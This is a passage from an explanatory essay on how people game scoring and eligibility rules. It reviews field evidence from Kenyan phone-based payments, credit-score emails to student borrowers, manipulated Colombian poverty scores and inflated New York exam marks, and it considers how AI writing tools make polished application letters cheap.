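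In the experiment, people's responses were roughly proportional to the reward, as the formula implies, although they reacted less to penalties than to payments. People differed widely in how easily they could change their behaviour, with someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finding it twice as easy as someone at the 10th. Self-reported technical skill explained only a small part of this difference, so a lender couldn't easily have told who was good at gaming.

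The payments were about the size of a typical digital loan in Kenya at the time, so the incentives were realistic for that market. But each rule lasted only a week, and phone use predicted people's traits poorly even before anyone tried to game the rules. It explained about 3% of the variation in income. Gaming may do more damage to a rule that starts out accurate, because there is more accuracy to lose.

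The experiment can't show whether a published rule encourages improvement. The right payment depended on a trait that the researchers had already measured, and making more calls for a week doesn't raise anyone's income. The design therefore made every response gaming. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* notes that its model leaves out behaviour that causes the outcome. A test of improvement would need an outcome that people can change, such as repayment, and would have to follow them long enough to see whether it changed.

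### Showing borrowers their credit scores

An American experiment with student loan borrowers comes closer to such a test. In *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?*, Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman (2019) studied 406,994 customers of the lender Sallie Mae, which had begun to show borrowers their credit scores on its website. About 90% of them, chosen at random, were emailed every quarter that their latest score was available. The rest could see their scores but received no emails. The web page gave the score and two main reasons for it, such as a late payment or a short credit history, but not the formula.

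After a year, 17.5% of borrowers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The share was 0.7 percentage points lower among those who got emails, and their average score was 0.7 points higher. These effects are small partly because fewer than half of the recipients opened an email in the first year, and the emails raised the share who looked at their score by only 8 percentage points. If the emails helped only by getting people to look at their score, looking lowered the chance of a late payment by about 9 percentage points and raised the score by about 8 points.

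This is better evidence of improvement than a higher score alone, because a lender benefits when a borrower pays on time. Borrowers could also have tried to raise their scores by opening more credit cards, but the number of cards rose by only about one for every hundred borrowers. That increase was no longer statistically significant after Homonoff and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes. People who saw their scores seem to have responded mainly by paying their bills.

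It is less clear that they did so for the reason the models give. In a follow-up survey, which only 3,511 borrowers answered, those in the email group were less likely to overestimate their scores, but no better at identifying the actions that improve a score. Emails that also explained how a credit score affects future loans and rentals worked no better than those that didn't. In a best-response model, people act because they know what the rule rewards and what the reward is worth. These borrowers may have acted simply because they learned that their score was lower than they had thought.

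The largest effect was among borrowers with scores from 600 to 638, whose late payments fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 for everyone else. That range includes 620, a common minimum for American mortgages, so these borrowers might have been trying to reach a cutoff. A simpler explanation is that late payments were rare among people with higher scores, and many of those with lower scores had debts more than 90 days overdue, which are harder to put right.

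The reduction in late payments was largest after 12 to 15 months and no longer statistically significant after two years, though the gain in scores lasted. Borrowers who stopped receiving emails after three quarters did as well a year later as those who continued to receive them. The experiment supports giving people feedback on their scores, but it doesn't test the effect of a lender publishing its whole formula.

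### Officials and teachers who change the scores

Some of the clearest evidence of gaming comes from systems where someone other than the person who benefits changes the score. In the 1990s, Colombia began using a poverty score from 0 to 100 to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Local officials interviewed households about their housing, utilities, education and family, and a computer program calculated the score. Urban families qualified if they scored 47 or less.

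Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. The government gave local officials the formula some time after July 1997. From 1998, far fewer people scored just above 47 than just below it, and the gap grew over time. National household surveys, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, showed no such gap.

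Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose families had answers suspiciously similar to those of other families interviewed in the same town and month. Of these people, 97% were below the cutoff, and 91% had been interviewed after 1997. One town recorded about 45,000 interviews in one day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions. The people lived in different neighbourhoods, so they are unlikely to have copied each other. Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the national health and social security budget.

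Politics seems to have been one of the motives. The drop at the cutoff was larger in towns where the previous election had been close, but only in the six months before mayoral elections. There was also some evidence that towns with more newspaper readers and community organisations had less manipulation. Households cheated too, reportedly by hiding possessions or borrowing children, but their lies alone would hardly explain 45,000 matching interviews.

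This differs from the standard model in who responds and in the effort and risk involved. An official who changes a thousand scores gains votes and risks getting caught, while the families may do nothing. Moving a score further adds little effort or risk. Copying a set of answers, for example, takes no more work if they give a score of 31 than if they give 47. That may be why scores in the town with the identical interviews didn't stop at 47, as best responses would if every extra point took more effort or risk.

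New York had a similar problem with its Regents Examinations, which students must pass to finish high school. Teachers marked the exams at their own schools. Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) estimated in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that teachers had inflated about 40% of the marks near the pass levels. According to a Stanford University article by Andrews (2016), students were five times as likely to get the minimum pass mark of 65 as to get 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

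Even here, teachers responded only partly as an exact model would predict. Many students still failed by a point, although teachers knew the pass mark and could add a point with little effort. If every teacher had thought a pass was worth the risk, there would have been no marks just below the pass mark. Teachers were more likely to help students who had otherwise done well, so they may have been judging who deserved to pass.

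In the final version of their study, Dee and colleagues estimated how the extra points affected students, using reforms that ended the practice. An inflated mark made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 percentage points less likely to take advanced courses. Models of gaming usually assume that gaming leaves the outcome unchanged, but here a false pass helped students graduate and may have reduced what some of them went on to learn, perhaps because they no longer had to study for another attempt.

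Gaming by the people or institutions being judged is also well documented. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* cites an Indonesian study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, to look poorer. It also lists research on report cards for health providers, where gaming and improvement can be hard to tell apart. A hospital that publishes its survival rate can raise it by treating patients better or by avoiding the sickest ones. Adjusting for the severity of patients' illnesses helps only if the hospital records severity honestly.

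In these studies, manipulation is easier to detect than real improvement because it leaves traces in the records, such as a gap in the scores or thousands of identical answers. If some Colombian families had become less poor, or some New York students had worked harder to reach 65, the researchers wouldn't have found a suspicious pattern. The number of documented cases of gaming is therefore weak evidence of how common gaming is compared with improvement.

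### Mistakes and inexact responses

Most models assume that people work out exactly what the rule rewards. In the Kenya experiment, when the formula was hidden, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behaviour across all the traits went in the direction that the rule rewarded. For example, people who were told to act like a high earner made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, the opposite of what would have raised their payment, though these changes could have been due to chance. When people saw the formula, 75% of the changes went in the rewarded direction.

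Secrecy worked fairly well in this experiment. The hidden standard rule's error was only about 3% higher than in weeks when payments didn't depend on behaviour. But people had little chance to learn the rule, because each challenge lasted a week and nobody who had seen the formula for a trait later faced a hidden rule for the same trait. Loan applicants can compare results with friends over several years, as in the models of Ghalme and colleagues.

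In focus groups, people had trouble with decimals and complicated calculations, as Björkegren and colleagues explain in a 2026 appendix to the study. The app therefore rounded the numbers in the formula and offered "5 shillings for every 10 calls" instead of half a shilling per call. Each rule used at most three features, partly so that people could read it on a small screen. The results don't show how well people would respond to a published rule with hundreds of features, even if they had a legal right to see it.

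Small departures from the exact best response can change which rule is best. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt argued in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) that assuming exact best responses makes a model's predictions brittle, and they proposed a model with noisy responses instead. In the lending example, suppose a hundred applicants all start at 590 and extra points raise their chance of repayment as before, from 75% at 590 to the break-even level of 80% at 600. In the exact model, everyone is willing to gain up to 20 points. In the noisy model, people misjudge the effort, so their limits are spread evenly between 15 and 25 points.

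| Cutoff | Loans, exact model | Lender's gain, exact model | Loans, noisy model | Lender's gain, noisy model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605 | 100 | 2.5 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 608 | 100 | 4.0 | 70 | 2.8 |
| 610 | 100 | 5.0 | 50 | 2.5 |
| 611 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 2.2 |

In the exact model, the best cutoff is 610, the highest score that everyone will reach, and at 611 nobody tries. With noise, the number of loans falls gradually as the cutoff rises, the best cutoff is slightly lower, and a cutoff of 610 earns only half of what the exact model predicts. The best rule in an exact model is often right at the point beyond which people stop trying, because the lender wants as much improvement as people will tolerate. The 70% lottery for the middle group in the three-group example was fragile for the same reason.

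The field evidence fits a gradual response better, but it isn't conclusive. Payments in Kenya rose steadily with behaviour, so people had no cutoff to aim for, and the emails to student borrowers didn't mention one. The sharp jumps in Colombia and New York came from officials and teachers who knew the cutoff and could write down almost any score. A borrower trying to gain 20 points has much less control over their score.

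### When gaming becomes nearly free

The cost of a response can also change after a decision maker chooses a rule. In Kenya, texts were the easiest behaviour to change partly because they were cheap, and the price of a text can fall. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that decision makers could sometimes estimate costs from market prices and update them when prices change. In their formula, halving the cost of a behaviour doubles how much people change it for the same reward.

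AI writing tools have changed cover letters, application essays and résumés much more. A polished letter used to take time and some skill, so an employer could learn something about the writer from it. An applicant can now produce one in a few minutes. The effect on a decision rule depends on whether the tools reduce everyone's effort by the same proportion or make it equal.

In Spence's example, any education requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the two groups of workers, because education costs one group twice as much as the other. If a new tool cut both costs by 90%, a requirement between 10 and 20 units would still separate them. If the tool made the cost the same for both groups, no requirement would separate them, because both groups would find the same requirements worth meeting. Cover letters have a further problem. Their quality has an upper limit, so once everyone can easily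 produce the best possible letter, an employer can't ask for a better one.

The result is less drastic in Frankel and Kartik's model if the score starts out informative, because the employer should still give it some weight. If manipulation became three times as easy for everyone in their main example, the best weight on the score would fall from 0.59 to about 0.33, and the average squared error would rise from 0.29 to 0.56.

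The harm in that model comes from differences in gaming ability, so an AI tool that raised everybody's score by the same amount would not hurt the employer. A tool that helped weak writers most would hurt the employer, because it would remove the differences the employer was trying to measure. It could still make hiring fairer if writing had little to do with the job, for example by helping the non-native speakers whom Milli and colleagues describe.

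A decision maker that estimated costs before these tools existed may therefore be wrong about both the level of cost and who finds a change easy. Raising the cutoff corrects only the first mistake. To correct the second, an employer would probably have to rely more on evidence that a tool can't supply, such as supervised work or a conversation about the application. That would also take more of the applicant's time.

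### Have these methods left the laboratory?

In October 2025, Björkegren and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had estimated people's responses, built a rule around them and tested it on people who could really manipulate it. Their own rules paid out real money, but only as part of an experiment. They say it is more common to use only features that seem hard to manipulate, or to keep the rule secret and retrain it when people find out how to game it.

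In 2003, Colombia began a second census of the poor with a new questionnaire and a formula that it kept secret, and it restricted interviews before elections in some towns. Camacho and Conover also recommend better detection and stronger penalties for cheating. These measures suit a system in which officials alter the records. A rule designed around each household's costs could do little about an official who can enter any answer.

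Björkegren and colleagues used their estimated costs to simulate the two common approaches, which are leaving out the features that are easiest to manipulate and retraining the rule. Leaving out those features made the rules more stable but sometimes less accurate, because some of them were among the most useful. Retraining came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse. For predicting intelligence, it eventually did worse than a rule that was never retrained.

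One obstacle to using robust rules is that somebody has to measure how hard each behaviour is to change. The Kenyan experiment did this by paying people to change one behaviour at a time over several weeks. A cheaper method is to ask people to guess. In a separate survey, 171 people, including researchers and online workers, estimated how much Kenyans would change their phone use for a given reward. They generally overestimated how easy the changes would be, and their estimates correlated at only 0.30 with the experiment's measurements.

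Even these rough guesses could help. Björkegren and colleagues report in their appendix that, according to their model, a published income rule based on the survey would have had an error of $3.64, compared with $3.88 for the standard rule and $3.59 for one based on the measured costs. The survey brought no benefit for intelligence. The gain for income may also be smaller in practice, because gaming harmed the standard rule much less in a test on real people than the model had predicted.
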